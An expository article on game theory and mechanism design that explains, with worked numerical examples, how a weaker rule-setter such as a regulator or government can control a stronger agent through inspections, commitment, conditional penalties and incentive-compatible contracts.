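# How a weaker rule-setter can control a stronger agent, and when it cannot

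## Rule-setters, agents and what it means to be stronger

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. Mechanism design, a neighbouring field, studies what rules to set for people who have their own aims and information. Both fields deal with relationships in which the party that sets the rules is weaker than the party subject to them. A regulator knows less about a power station than the company that runs it. A parliament has no soldiers apart from the army it is supposed to command. Such rule-setters often get obedience anyway, but sometimes they lose control completely.

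The *rule-setter* is the party that announces how it will reward, punish or otherwise respond to what another party does. The *agent* acts under those rules and pursues its own aims. Economists usually call the rule-setter the principal, and people who study inspections call the two parties the inspector and the inspectee.

### A regulator and a polluting firm

Suppose the law requires a factory to filter its waste. The filter costs money, so the owner would rather leave it off. An environmental regulator can send someone to look, but that costs money too. This is an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee meets legal obligations that it has an incentive to violate (von Stengel, 2014). Arms control, tax audits and fare dodging have the same structure. The example here simplifies a model from *Environmental Enforcement with Endogenous Ambient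 Monitoring* (Franckx, 2002) to one firm and uses invented numbers.

The regulator and the firm are the *players*. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well a player does in a given outcome. Running the filter costs the firm 2. Leaving it off costs nothing unless the regulator inspects, in which case the firm pays a fine of 10. An inspection costs the regulator 1, and it counts the damage from unfiltered waste as a loss of 6. Catching a violator is worth 4 to the regulator. Franckx suggests, for instance, that its staff's careers may depend on how many violators they find. Each cell below gives the regulator's payoff first and the firm's second.

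| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator inspects** | −1, −2 | −3, −10 |
| **Regulator stays away** | 0, −2 | −6, 0 |

A player's *best response* is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. If the firm complies, the regulator's best response is not to inspect, because inspecting would lower its payoff by 1. If the regulator doesn't inspect, the firm's best response is to violate. The regulator's best response to a violation is to inspect, and the firm's best response to an inspection is to comply. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. No cell of this table is an equilibrium, because in every cell one of the players could do better by switching actions.

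There is an equilibrium once the players can *randomise*, or choose their actions with certain probabilities. If the regulator inspects one time in five, the firm expects to lose 10 × 1/5 = 2 by violating, exactly what the filter costs, so it has no reason to prefer either course. If the firm violates one time in four, the regulator expects to gain 4 × 1/4 = 1 from an inspection, exactly what the inspection costs. Neither can do better by changing its own probabilities. The one in four can also stand for the share of firms, among many, that leave the filter off.

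Each player's odds depend on the *other* player's payoffs. If the fine doubles to 20, the firm still violates a quarter of the time, but the inspection rate drops to one in ten. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, treat this as a serious defect in the classical analysis. In their simulations, where limited numbers of citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers, heavy penalties do suppress crime. The one-quarter violation rate is therefore a property of this equilibrium, and it would be rash to treat it as a general law of enforcement.

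So far the regulator knows everything about the firm except whether the filter is running. This is a problem of *hidden action*, where the agent does something the rule-setter cannot see. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, distinguish it from hidden knowledge, where the agent has *private information* about, say, its own costs. A real regulator usually faces both. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, models a regulator that caps a firm's pollution without knowing how clean the firm's technology is. Suppose a clean firm can operate under a cap of 2 units, while a dirty one would close under any cap below 5. The clean firm then has an incentive to claim it is dirty. The regulator can set the cap at 5 for everyone, which lets clean firms pollute more than they need to, set it at 2, which makes dirty firms close, or pay for an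 inspection to find out which type the firm is.

### Three ways to be stronger

"Stronger" can mean at least three things, and arguments about control go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The most familiar way an agent can be stronger is by *knowing more*. The textbook example is a utility and its regulator. Many regulators cap the price that a water or electricity company may charge and let the company keep whatever it saves by cutting costs. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) points out that the company therefore gains by persuading the regulator, before the cap is set, that its costs are high. Afterwards it cuts those costs, keeps the profit for a few years, and claims high costs again when the cap comes up for renewal. When the French economist Jean Tirole began research on regulation in the early 1980s, many people could see the questions but found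 them difficult to solve (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2014).

A rule-setter can lack quite basic information. In 2025 a commission on the water industry of England and Wales found that "no single body has a whole view of the state of infrastructure", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The commission proposed a single English regulator to take over work then split among four bodies. This would put scattered knowledge in one place, but would not by itself give the regulator information that only the companies have.

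An agent may also be able to *do more or work out more* than the rule-setter. Legislatures hand technical matters to expert agencies for this reason. Laffont and Martimort quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who points out that the principal picks an agent for its specialised knowledge and so can never fully check its performance. The regulator in the running example is also an agent, since it answers to a legislature. In a companion paper, Franckx (2002) has the legislature write the standards and the fines while the agency, whose aims differ somewhat, decides whom to inspect. The legislature has no inspectors of its own, so enforcement depends entirely on the agency. In Franckx's model, if an inspection costs the agency more than it gains by catching a violator, the agency never inspects and the firms never comply, however large a fine the legislature sets.

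An agent can also be stronger because it has *more force or better alternatives*. An army under a civilian government is the extreme case. The government appoints and pays the generals, but if they refuse an order, the troops it would normally send to compel them are under their command. Egypt's president Mohamed Morsi appointed Abdel Fattah el-Sisi to head the armed forces in August 2012, and in July 2013 el-Sisi removed Morsi from office. A firm's strength may come instead from its alternatives. In Ahmadzadeh's model, the firm can reject any cap by shutting down or relocating, and both sides then get nothing from the relationship. Because the firm can leave, no punishment can push its payoff below what it would get by leaving.

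An agent can have one of these strengths without the others. A small company with a secret recipe knows more than its regulator but is weaker in every other way. A general may have no secrets from the government and still command more force than it can resist.

For the same reason, a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Inspection in Ahmadzadeh's model reveals a firm's technology exactly, so the clean firm can no longer bluff and the regulator can hold it to 2. But the dirty firm still leaves under any cap below 5, and knowing exactly how dirty it is doesn't help the regulator stop it. On a larger scale, a government can't stop its generals just by reading every message they send.

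More inspections may also fail against an agent that is more skilled than the inspector. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies game theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Under the theory, inspectors should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and Munich's actual figures came close to that. The theory also implies that the fines should just cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 they covered only about half, according to the city treasurer. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual dodgers often recognise the inspectors before the inspectors reach them. The calculation assumed random checks, and for these passengers the checks were no longer random. *Environmental regulation and tax evasion when the regulator has incomplete information* (2024) studies another form of evasion, in which a firm pays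 tax on the emissions it reports and may report less than it emits.

Heavier penalties, by contrast, can work even if the rule-setter never learns the agent's secrets, provided that the agent can pay and cannot leave. But a lack of knowledge can also weaken the penalties. *Weak Enforcement of Environmental Policies* considers an agency that does not know how wealthy a firm is, and concludes that both the fines and the chance of an investigation end up lower than a fully informed agency would choose.

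Laffont and Martimort make a stronger claim about knowledge, arguing that the principal can write a contract that perfectly controls an agent with different aims if the agent has no private information. On this view, superior skill is a problem only to the extent that it lets the agent hide something. The claim is right within their framework, which they acknowledge assumes a benevolent court that will enforce the contract and penalise whoever breaks it. That is a fair approximation for a regulator and a local factory, but not for a government and its army, where the whole difficulty is enforcing the rules.

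### What a rule-setter can fix

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, breaks an organisation into six components: who takes part, how they are arranged, which actions are open to them, what they want, what they know, and in what order they move. With one regulator and one firm, the first two are given. The other four come down to three things that the regulator, as the weaker party, can try to settle in advance.

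The rule-setter can set the consequences of each action through fines, subsidies, permits or outright bans. According to Novikov, banning the tempting alternatives works at least as well as paying the agent to forgo them, provided that enforcing the ban costs no more than the payment would. That condition is hard to meet when the agent has many alternatives or well-hidden ones.

It can also affect *what each side knows*. In Franckx's model, the agency can measure total pollution in, say, a river before it visits any factory. From the reading, the agency learns how many firms comply, but not which ones, and then inspects either all of them or none. Since the reading costs money, it is worth taking only when compliance is intermediate. If nearly every firm violates, the agency will inspect anyway, and if nearly every firm complies, it won't inspect.

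The firm's knowledge matters as much as the regulator's. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), the firm does not know whether the inspector has the capacity to audit, and has to judge from whether audits arrive. The inspector does not know whether the firm would comply regardless. A weak inspector benefits from keeping the firm unsure, which is harder after a year without audits.

Finally, it matters *who moves first*. In the table, neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. Suppose instead that the regulator announces it will inspect slightly more than one time in five, and the firm believes it. Violation would then cost the firm more on average than the filter does, so the firm complies every time. The regulator's expected loss falls from 1.5 to a little over 0.2, although the fine, the cost of inspection and what each player can observe are unchanged. Avenhaus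 also derives full compliance from a credible announcement in a model of arms-control verification.

Once the firm complies, however, every inspection wastes money, and the regulator would rather skip it. A *commitment* is an announcement that a party will carry out even when it would later prefer not to. Commitments are harder to make than mere announcements, and they don't always benefit the party making them. *Commitment versus Flexibility*, by Leshem and Tabbach, compares an enforcer that commits first with one that waits, sees how much violation there is and adjusts its effort. Which does better depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other, and sometimes the enforcer should wait.

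### The dispute

Theorists and political scientists disagree about how far a weaker rule-setter can control a stronger agent. Some think it can offset the agent's strength, but they differ on how. The rule-setter might bind itself in advance, which the economist Thomas Schelling saw as a source of power in itself. It might also design rules under which the agent does best by revealing what it knows, rely on detection and penalties, or play rivals off against one another. Others think these methods assume too much. Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of mechanism design, asked who guards the guardians. The people who carry out inspections and collect fines have aims of their own, so on this view rules have only as much force as the enforcers choose to give them. Another objection is that the rule-setter has to foresee what the agent might do, and an agent that can think of more than the rule-setter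 can will eventually find something the rules don't cover.

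## The view that power lies in committing first

### An advantage without superior strength

In *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934), the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied markets with only a few sellers, including the case where one seller commits to its output before another. Suppose two equally strong firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price equals 12 minus the number of units on sale. If both choose their output at the same time, each produces 4 units in equilibrium, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

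Now suppose one firm, the *leader*, chooses first, and the other, the *follower*, sees that choice before making its own. The follower's best response is to produce half the difference between 12 and the leader's output. If the leader produces 6, the follower produces 3. The price falls to 3, the leader earns 18, and the follower earns 9.

The leader gains because the follower has to take the 6 units as given. Its information, technology and finances are no better than the follower's. If the leader could still change its mind, it would cut back to 4.5 units once the follower had settled on 3, and earn a little over 20. A follower that expected this would produce more than 3, and the leader's plan would fail. Moving early therefore helps only if the leader can't change its choice afterwards. On this view, a rule-setter is a leader and the agent is its follower, and the rule-setter's power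 depends on how firmly it can commit itself.

### Weakness as a bargaining asset

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling turned this into a general claim about power, arguing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he hit on the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then saw it in practice constantly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

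His main example is a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply refusing to pay more is unconvincing, because the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the bet to prove that he won't go above $16,000. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets his price because he has made paying more worse for himself.

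Schelling concludes that intelligence, wealth and military strength can be handicaps in bargaining. A threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone who doesn't understand it. Donors may help a government that can't collect its own taxes but turn away a more competent one. American negotiators may make several concessions if they are free to, but can hold their position if bound by a law that Congress has no time to change.

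Some of Schelling's briefest examples come closest to the problem of a weak rule-setter. Police officers in some places carried numbered tickets that nobody could erase. An officer who wrote down the car's licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer let the driver off, so threats were pointless. The driver may be richer, better connected and physically stronger than the officer, but these advantages don't help when the officer can't cancel the ticket. Similarly, a rule at Yale, where Schelling taught, barred instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it.

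Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident when the other party no longer could. A committed party deliberately leaves that last chance to its opponent. Many threats rely on this. Some threats only tell the opponent what the threatener would do anyway, but others concern an act the threatener does not want to carry out, before or after the event. With the second kind, the threatener does best to make carrying out the threat as certain as possible, because then it will probably never have to do so.

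The agent can also use these tactics. Schelling writes that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. A firm that has already built its plant can't be deterred from building it. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, they deadlock because neither can retreat. A commitment is also useless if the other side doesn't know about it, and a third party can sometimes undo it. In the house sale, the seller could find the person who took the bet and offer a modest sum to cancel it.

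Schelling's evidence consists of examples, which make the mechanism plausible but do not show how often it decides the outcome. He also concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether a party used the tactic on purpose, by instinct or by accident. His argument does establish that the ability to bind oneself is separate from ordinary strength, so a weak party may have more of it than a strong one, though this is not guaranteed.

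### How much a commitment is worth

Game theorists have since worked out when commitment helps and by how much. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives the main result, and their "quality game" is a good introduction to it. A supplier decides whether to provide high or low quality, and a customer decides whether to buy. The supplier's payoff comes first in each cell.

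| | Customer buys | Customer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier and the customer choose at the same time, the supplier earns 1 more from low quality whatever the customer does. The customer can work this out and doesn't buy, so each gets 1. If the supplier can commit to high quality and the customer sees this, the customer buys and each gets 2.

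The supplier can do better still by committing to a coin toss between high and low quality. The customer then expects (2 + 0)/2 = 1 from buying, the same as from staying away. If the customer buys, the supplier expects (2 + 3)/2 = 5/2. The customer must know the odds but not the result of the toss, since nobody would knowingly buy low quality.

The theorem covers *generic* two-player games, roughly those without coincidental ties among the payoffs. In such games, a leader that can commit to a randomised strategy earns at least as much as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It also earns at least as much as in any correlated equilibrium, where the players act on signals from a shared source.

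To see why, take any equilibrium of the simultaneous game and let the leader commit to its strategy from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response. If the follower was randomising among several actions, at least one of them gives the leader its equilibrium payoff or more. The leader can adjust its own probabilities very slightly so that the follower strictly prefers that action. The leader can therefore always get at least arbitrarily close to its equilibrium payoff, and sometimes, as in the quality game, it can get far more.

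*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) proves that if a leader's best commitment in a game without such ties is a single definite action, that action is already part of an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The best commitment can therefore beat every equilibrium only if it is random. In the quality game, a definite promise of high quality also beats the equilibrium, but it isn't the best commitment available. The theorem doesn't apply to Stackelberg's duopoly because it covers only games with a finite list of actions, and firms in the duopoly can vary their output continuously.

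The follower isn't always worse off when the leader commits first. The customer gains from the promise of high quality and does no worse under the coin toss. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost items and the lower claimant earns a bonus, so in equilibrium both claim the minimum. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that the leader's best commitment gives both players equal payoffs, close to the best they could reach together. They also find the conditions under which the follower in a two-by-two game is worse off than in any equilibrium of simultaneous play.

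A more practical worry is that the best random commitment often leaves the follower indifferent between responses. At exactly fifty-fifty, the customer loses nothing by staying away, but if the customer does, the supplier gets 1/2 instead of 5/2. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this is typical. When both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a definite action to which the follower has a single best response, or a random one to which the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader.

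The leader can solve this by giving up a little of its payoff. If the supplier promises high quality 60 per cent of the time, the customer expects 1.2 from buying, which is a real reason to buy, and the supplier still expects 2.4. A regulator can do the same by announcing slightly more inspections than it needs. The margin must be large enough to cover the follower's mistakes as well as ties, so Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that assume the follower may choose something slightly worse than its best response.

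Several security agencies already use such commitments. Bulinski and colleagues list systems for Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals, the US Coast Guard, fare inspection and wildlife patrols. These defenders can't be everywhere, and attackers can watch them before acting, so they randomize their patrols, choosing the odds on the assumption that attackers will learn them. The deployments show that agencies find the approach usable, but not that attackers changed their plans. The theory also assumes that followers see the commitment clearly, which the economist Kyle Bagwell challenged in the 1990s.

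The theorem covers one leader and one follower. Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. One problem is that followers respond to each other as well as to the leader. Suppose two firms each find it worthwhile to break a rule only if the other breaks it too. Even if the leader commits to what it would do in the equilibrium where both obey, the firms may settle on the one where both disobey. A regulator of a whole industry therefore can't rely on the two-player result.

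### Announcing a response to every action

The leaders so far have announced what they will do regardless of what the follower does. Most real rules are conditional. For example, a firm keeps its licence if it filters its waste and loses it otherwise. The Soviet mathematician Yuri Germeier worked out how much a leader can achieve with a conditional announcement, and published the main theorem in 1971. Control theorists elsewhere studied nearly the same problem under the name *inverse* or *reverse Stackelberg game*. According to Novikov, important papers in that literature don't cite Germeier and contain no comparable theorem.

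The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Game with a hierarchy structure* describes Germeier's basic games. In Γ₁ the leader picks an action x₁ and announces it, and the agent then picks x₂. This is Stackelberg's arrangement, and control by prices is an example. In Γ₂ the leader first announces a function that specifies its reply to every possible x₂, and acts after seeing the agent's choice. Control by penalties and rewards works this way. Germeier measures the leader's success by its *guaranteed result*, the most it can be sure of getting if the agent, when indifferent between actions, picks the one that is worst for the leader. G₁ and G₂ are the guaranteed results in Γ₁ and Γ₂.

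To find G₂, one first asks what the agent can secure for itself. Write f₁ for the leader's payoff and f₂ for the agent's. For each action open to the agent, suppose that the leader replies in the way that hurts the agent most. The best of these worst cases is the agent's *security level*:

L₂ = max over x₂ of [ min over x₁ of f₂(x₁, x₂) ]

No rule can hold the agent below L₂, because the agent can always take the action that secures it. Among the combinations of actions that give the agent more than L₂, the leader picks the one it likes best. It then announces that it will do its part if the agent does the same, and that it will answer anything else with whatever hurts the agent most. The agent would now get at most L₂ by disobeying, so it obeys. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (Averboukh, 2014) proves that the outcomes a leader can bring about this way are exactly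 those that give the agent at least L₂, if the agent breaks ties in the leader's favour.

Germeier's more cautious formula is G₂ = max(K, M). K is the most the leader can get, or get arbitrarily close to, from combinations that pay the agent strictly more than L₂. If no such combination exists, or all of them are bad for the leader, the leader falls back on punishing every action except those with which the agent can secure L₂. If the agent takes one of those, the leader responds with whatever is best for itself. M is what the leader gets if the agent takes the one that is worst for the leader.

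A leader can gain much more from a conditional rule than from moving first. In an example from Averboukh, each player picks a number between −1 and 1. The agent's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and the leader's is its own number minus the agent's. If the leader moves first, it picks 1, the agent also picks 1, and the leader gets 0. If the leader instead promises to pick 1 if the agent picks −1, and threatens to pick −1 otherwise, the agent can't get more than 0. Picking −1 is then one of the agent's best responses, and it would give the leader 2. To avoid relying on a tie, the leader can ask for a number slightly above −1, which gives the agent a small gain for obeying.

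### The licence and the value of being shut down

The same reasoning applies to a regulator that can license a firm or close it, and a firm that can run clean or dirty. A licensed firm earns 3 if it runs clean and 5 if it runs dirty. If the regulator closes it, the firm earns r from whatever it does next, such as selling the land or moving abroad. The regulator's payoffs, listed first in each cell, are invented for illustration.

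| | Firm is clean | Firm is dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator licenses** | 4, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Regulator closes** | 0, r | 0, r |

Suppose r is 2. If the regulator only moves first, it can either license the firm, which will then run dirty, or close it. The better of these options gives the regulator 1, so G₁ = 1. Suppose the regulator instead announces that it will license the firm only if it runs clean. The firm earns 3 by running clean and 2 by running dirty and being closed, so it runs clean and the regulator gets 4. In Germeier's terms, L₂ = 2, licensed clean operation gives the firm more than L₂, and G₂ = K = 4.

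This is the sort of threat that interested Schelling. If the firm ran dirty anyway, the regulator would get 1 by licensing it and 0 by closing it, so the regulator would prefer to back down. The rule works only if the firm believes that the regulator won't back down. As long as the firm believes this, the regulator never has to close it.

Now suppose r is 4. The regulator is just as committed to the same rule and sees the firm's behaviour just as clearly, but the firm prefers being closed to running clean. The security level has risen to 4, and the only licensed outcome that beats it is the dirty one. G₂ falls to 1, no better than a plain first move. The rule "licensed only if clean" works when r is below 3 but fails when r is above 3, however firmly the regulator commits. At exactly 3 the firm is indifferent between closing and running clean, so a cautious regulator can't count on it to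 run clean.

The agent's payoff under punishment limits this kind of control. A firm with brilliant chemists whose work the regulator's staff can't follow will still obey if closure would leave it with 2, while a much less sophisticated firm won't obey if a good offer for its land means closure would leave it with 4. Superior ability matters to the extent that it raises the agent's payoff under punishment or lets it disobey unnoticed.

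The condition is hardest to meet when the agent has superior force. An army, for example, can stage a coup. If no response by the government could spoil the coup, the army's security level, L₂, is at least what the coup is worth to it, and no response the government commits to in advance can change that. The government's remaining option is to make obedience worth more to the army than L₂, which may be very expensive.

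Payments can enforce some rules that threats alone can't. Suppose r is 4 and the regulator adds a subsidy of slightly more than 1 for running clean. The firm then earns slightly more than 4 by obeying, and the regulator keeps almost 3, compared with the 1 it would get from a dirty firm. In general, the subsidy has to make up the difference between L₂ and what the agent would earn by obeying without it. A harsher punishment lowers L₂ and so reduces the subsidy needed. A rule-setter short of either threats or rewards can therefore often use the other.

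### When the agent can make its own plans conditional

In Γ₂ the agent has to choose an action before the leader responds. A more capable agent may be able to plan a response to each action the leader might take. In Γ₃ the agent chooses such a plan, a function giving x₂ for every x₁, and the leader announces in advance how it will respond to each possible plan.

Suppose a firm owns two sites and the regulator can close only one. If the firm must commit all its production to one site before the regulator acts, the regulator can shut down all of it. If the firm can instead wait and move production to whichever site stays open, it loses little from a closure. Being able to adjust raises the firm's security level, so the regulator can bring about fewer outcomes.

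In general, G₁ ≤ G₃ ≤ G₂. The leader can guarantee itself the most when it answers a fixed action, less when it answers a flexible plan, and the least when it just moves first, though some of these may be equal. In the licence example with r at 2, G₃ equals G₂ because the firm cannot soften closure by changing its behaviour.

The leader gains nothing from longer chains of reactions, in which each side plans its response to the other's plans. However many further layers are added, the leader's guaranteed result is either G₂ or G₃, depending on whether the number of layers is even or odd. In this model at least, an agent can't escape control just by thinking more levels ahead.

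Conditional rules also work better than simple first moves when there are several agents. Averboukh extends the result to many followers who play an equilibrium among themselves. A leader can make a given set of actions an equilibrium if each follower gets at least as much as it could secure by deviating alone and being punished. The leader can't guarantee that this is the only equilibrium, however, and Averboukh assumes that the followers settle on the one that suits the leader best. If the followers form a firm coalition and choose their actions together, they act as a single agent with a single security level.

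All of this requires the regulator to know r roughly. If r might be anywhere from 2 to 4, a rule without a subsidy may work perfectly or not at all, and a subsidy large enough for the worst case overpays a firm that would have complied without one. When the same game repeats indefinitely, Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes procedures by which the leader learns from the agent's responses and eventually does almost as well as if it had known the agent's payoffs from the start. A firm that expected this would have good reason to misrepresent its r in the early rounds.

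## The view that good design can make up for missing knowledge

A regulator that doesn't know what a firm would have left if it closed can ask the firm. The firm will tell the truth only if it can't do better by lying, so the regulator needs rules that ensure this. Economists who study mechanism design have worked out how to write such rules and what they cost. They think a rule-setter that knows less than the agent can still get much of what a fully informed one would get.

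### Why it is enough to ask

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that specify which messages or actions agents can choose and what outcome follows from each. Auctions, tax returns and licensing procedures are all mechanisms. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each agent does best by reporting truthfully and following instructions. Hurwicz introduced this idea in 1972.

A rule-setter can't compare every possible mechanism, because it could always add more rounds of bargaining, appeals or lotteries. The *revelation principle* narrows the search to mechanisms that ask the agents for their private information and make honesty an equilibrium. These mechanisms can produce any equilibrium outcome that other mechanisms can. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. Several economists then extended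 it independently, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

To prove this, suppose that in some elaborate procedure, a low-cost firm does best by filing one set of documents and a high-cost firm by filing another. The regulator could instead ask the firm whether its costs are low or high, and then file the set that a firm with those costs would have filed. If a low-cost firm could gain by answering "high", it could also have gained by filing the high-cost documents in the original procedure. It couldn't, so it answers truthfully, and the outcome is the same as before.

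The argument also covers hidden actions. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, imagines a trustworthy mediator who hears everyone's private information and tells each person what to do. The mediator works out how each person would have lied and disobeyed under the old rules, and recommends what they would have ended up doing. Nobody has a reason to lie to this mediator or disobey, because the mediator already applies the strategy they would have chosen themselves.

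The principle is equally useful for showing what a rule-setter can't do. If no honest mechanism reaches an outcome, no mechanism does. In one of Myerson's examples, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $100 or $20 to a buyer, with equal odds, and each knows only their own value. If a mediator sets the price halfway between the values they report, an owner who values the object at $0 can expect to gain $30 by being honest and $45 by claiming $80. Even the best honest mechanism misses a worthwhile sale one time in twelve, so no other mechanism can miss fewer.

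That example is difficult partly because either party can refuse to trade. A *participation constraint* requires that an agent do at least as well under the rules as by staying out. It can be very restrictive when many people have to agree. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of French villages, which needed unanimity before they could drain marshes or enclose open fields. English villages didn't need unanimity, and they made these improvements much earlier.

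### The price of a firm's secret

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) applied this method to a regulator that doesn't know a monopolist's costs. The regulator sets prices and subsidies based on the costs the firm reports, and tries to maximise a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator buys a quantity q from a firm on behalf of the public, which values it at 10q − q²/2. The firm's cost per unit is either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The firm can refuse any contract and earn nothing. The regulator gives no weight to the firm's profit, so it wants to maximize the public's value minus the payment.

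If the regulator knew the firm's cost, it would buy until the last unit was worth what it cost to make. The last unit is worth 10 − q, so it would buy 8 units from a low-cost firm and 6 from a high-cost one. It would pay just enough to cover the firm's costs, 16 and 24 respectively, and net 32 and 18, for an average of 25.

Now suppose the regulator offers these same two contracts without knowing the firm's cost. A low-cost firm would claim to have high costs, since it could make the 6 units for 12 and collect 24. To prevent this, the regulator has to make the low-cost contract at least as profitable as the lie. If the high-cost contract is for q units at 4 each, a low-cost firm can earn 2q by lying, so the regulator has to leave it at least that much for telling the truth. Economists call this profit an *information rent*, the gain that a rule-setter must leave to an agent to make it reveal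 what it knows.

The rent depends on how much the regulator buys from the *high-cost* firm. If the regulator keeps the quantities at 8 and 6, the rent is 12 and the regulator nets 19 on average. If it cuts the high-cost quantity to 4, it nets 2 less from a high-cost firm, but the rent falls to 8, which saves it 4 with a low-cost firm. Since the two are equally likely, the cut raises its average to 20. Further cuts would cost more than they save. The best pair of contracts is therefore:

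| | Quantity | Payment | Profit if unit cost is 2 | Profit if unit cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger contract** | 8 | 24 | 8 | −8 |
| **Smaller contract** | 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

A low-cost firm earns 8 from either contract, so a small extra payment makes it choose the larger one. A high-cost firm chooses the smaller one. The regulator learns the firm's cost from its choice, without inspecting its books.

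If the regulator offered only a single contract that both kinds of firm would accept, its best choice would be 6 units for 24, which nets 18. That is 7 less than the 25 it could get if it knew the firm's cost. The pair of contracts recovers 2 of those 7, so design here makes up for less than a third of what the regulator loses by not knowing. Of the remaining 5, the expected rent accounts for 4 and the reduced output for 1.

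The division depends on the odds and on how much the regulator cares about the firm. Armstrong and Sappington (2014), in *Theory of Regulation*, give the price at which a high-cost firm should sell in the two-cost case:

price = c + [φ/(1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × Δ

Here c is the higher cost, Δ the difference between the two costs, φ the chance of the lower cost and α the weight on the firm's profit. With the numbers above, the price is 4 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 6, and the public buys 4 units. If three in four firms have low costs, the price rises to 10 and a high-cost firm sells nothing. The regulator accepts this so that low-cost firms gain nothing by imitating high-cost ones. But if the regulator values the firm's profit as much as the public's gain (α = 1), the price is 4, and the missing knowledge causes no loss by that standard.

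Hidden action creates a rent too. In another of Myerson's examples, a project needs 100 in capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time, while one who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time but takes private benefits worth 30. To make diligence worthwhile for a manager with no savings, society must pay 120 for success, or 60 on average. The project's expected return exceeds its capital cost by only 20, so society loses 40 on average after paying the manager.

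Punishing failure reduces the rent, but a manager who can refuse the job will accept only limited risk. Even the best mix of pay and punishment leaves society with a loss of 10. Society could profit by forcing the manager to take the job under threat of severe punishment, but Myerson calls this a terrible solution. A manager with more than 40 to stake on the project would remove the need for either. A richer agent is therefore easier to control here, because it has something to lose.

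How much good design can make up for missing knowledge depends on what is hidden and on the situation. If only the manager's talent is hidden, and running the project brings the manager no special benefit, a bad manager has no reason to pose as a good one, so the rule-setter doesn't have to pay for honesty. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) considers a firm that knows its customers better than the regulator does. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, the regulator can get the firm to use all its knowledge for the public's benefit. If each extra unit costs less, the regulator gets no benefit from the firm's knowledge and does best to set one price regardless of demand.

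### Control without payments

Many rule-setters can't pay an agent to be honest. A parliament doesn't usually pay a ministry to reveal what it knows, and a regulator may have no power to subsidise a firm. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies Baron and Myerson's problem without the payments. It gives conditions under which the regulator should just cap the price, and shows that it is sometimes best to set the cap so low that high-cost firms drop out.

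The economist Bengt Holmström posed the general problem in 1977. A principal has to make a decision, and an agent knows more about which decision is right but has different aims. Without payments, the agent's report matters only through the decision it leads to, so asking for a report amounts to letting the agent choose among the decisions that some report would produce. According to *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013), Holmström showed that a principal with full powers of commitment can do no better than to restrict the decisions and let the agent choose among them. The *permitted set* is the set of decisions from which the agent may choose freely.

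In the standard example, only the agent sees the *state* θ, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. It might measure how much a ministry needs to spend. The principal wants the action a to equal θ and loses (a − θ)². The agent wants a to equal θ + b, where b is a known *bias* between 0 and 1/2.

Suppose the principal sets a cap. The agent takes θ + b if the cap allows it, and otherwise goes as high as it can. Moving the cap slightly makes no difference in low states, because the agent wasn't going to reach it. It matters only when θ lies between the cap minus b and 1. In all of those states the agent takes the same action, the cap itself, so the cap should equal the average of those states. The average is the midpoint of the range:

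cap = (cap − b + 1)/2, so cap = 1 − b

With b at 1/4, the cap is 3/4. The agent overshoots by 1/4 in the lower half of states and takes 3/4 in the upper half. The principal's average loss is 1/24, compared with 1/16 if the agent had complete freedom and 1/12 if the principal fixed the action at 1/2. As b approaches 1/2, the cap falls towards 1/2 and the agent reaches it in nearly every state, so the agent's knowledge becomes useless to the principal.

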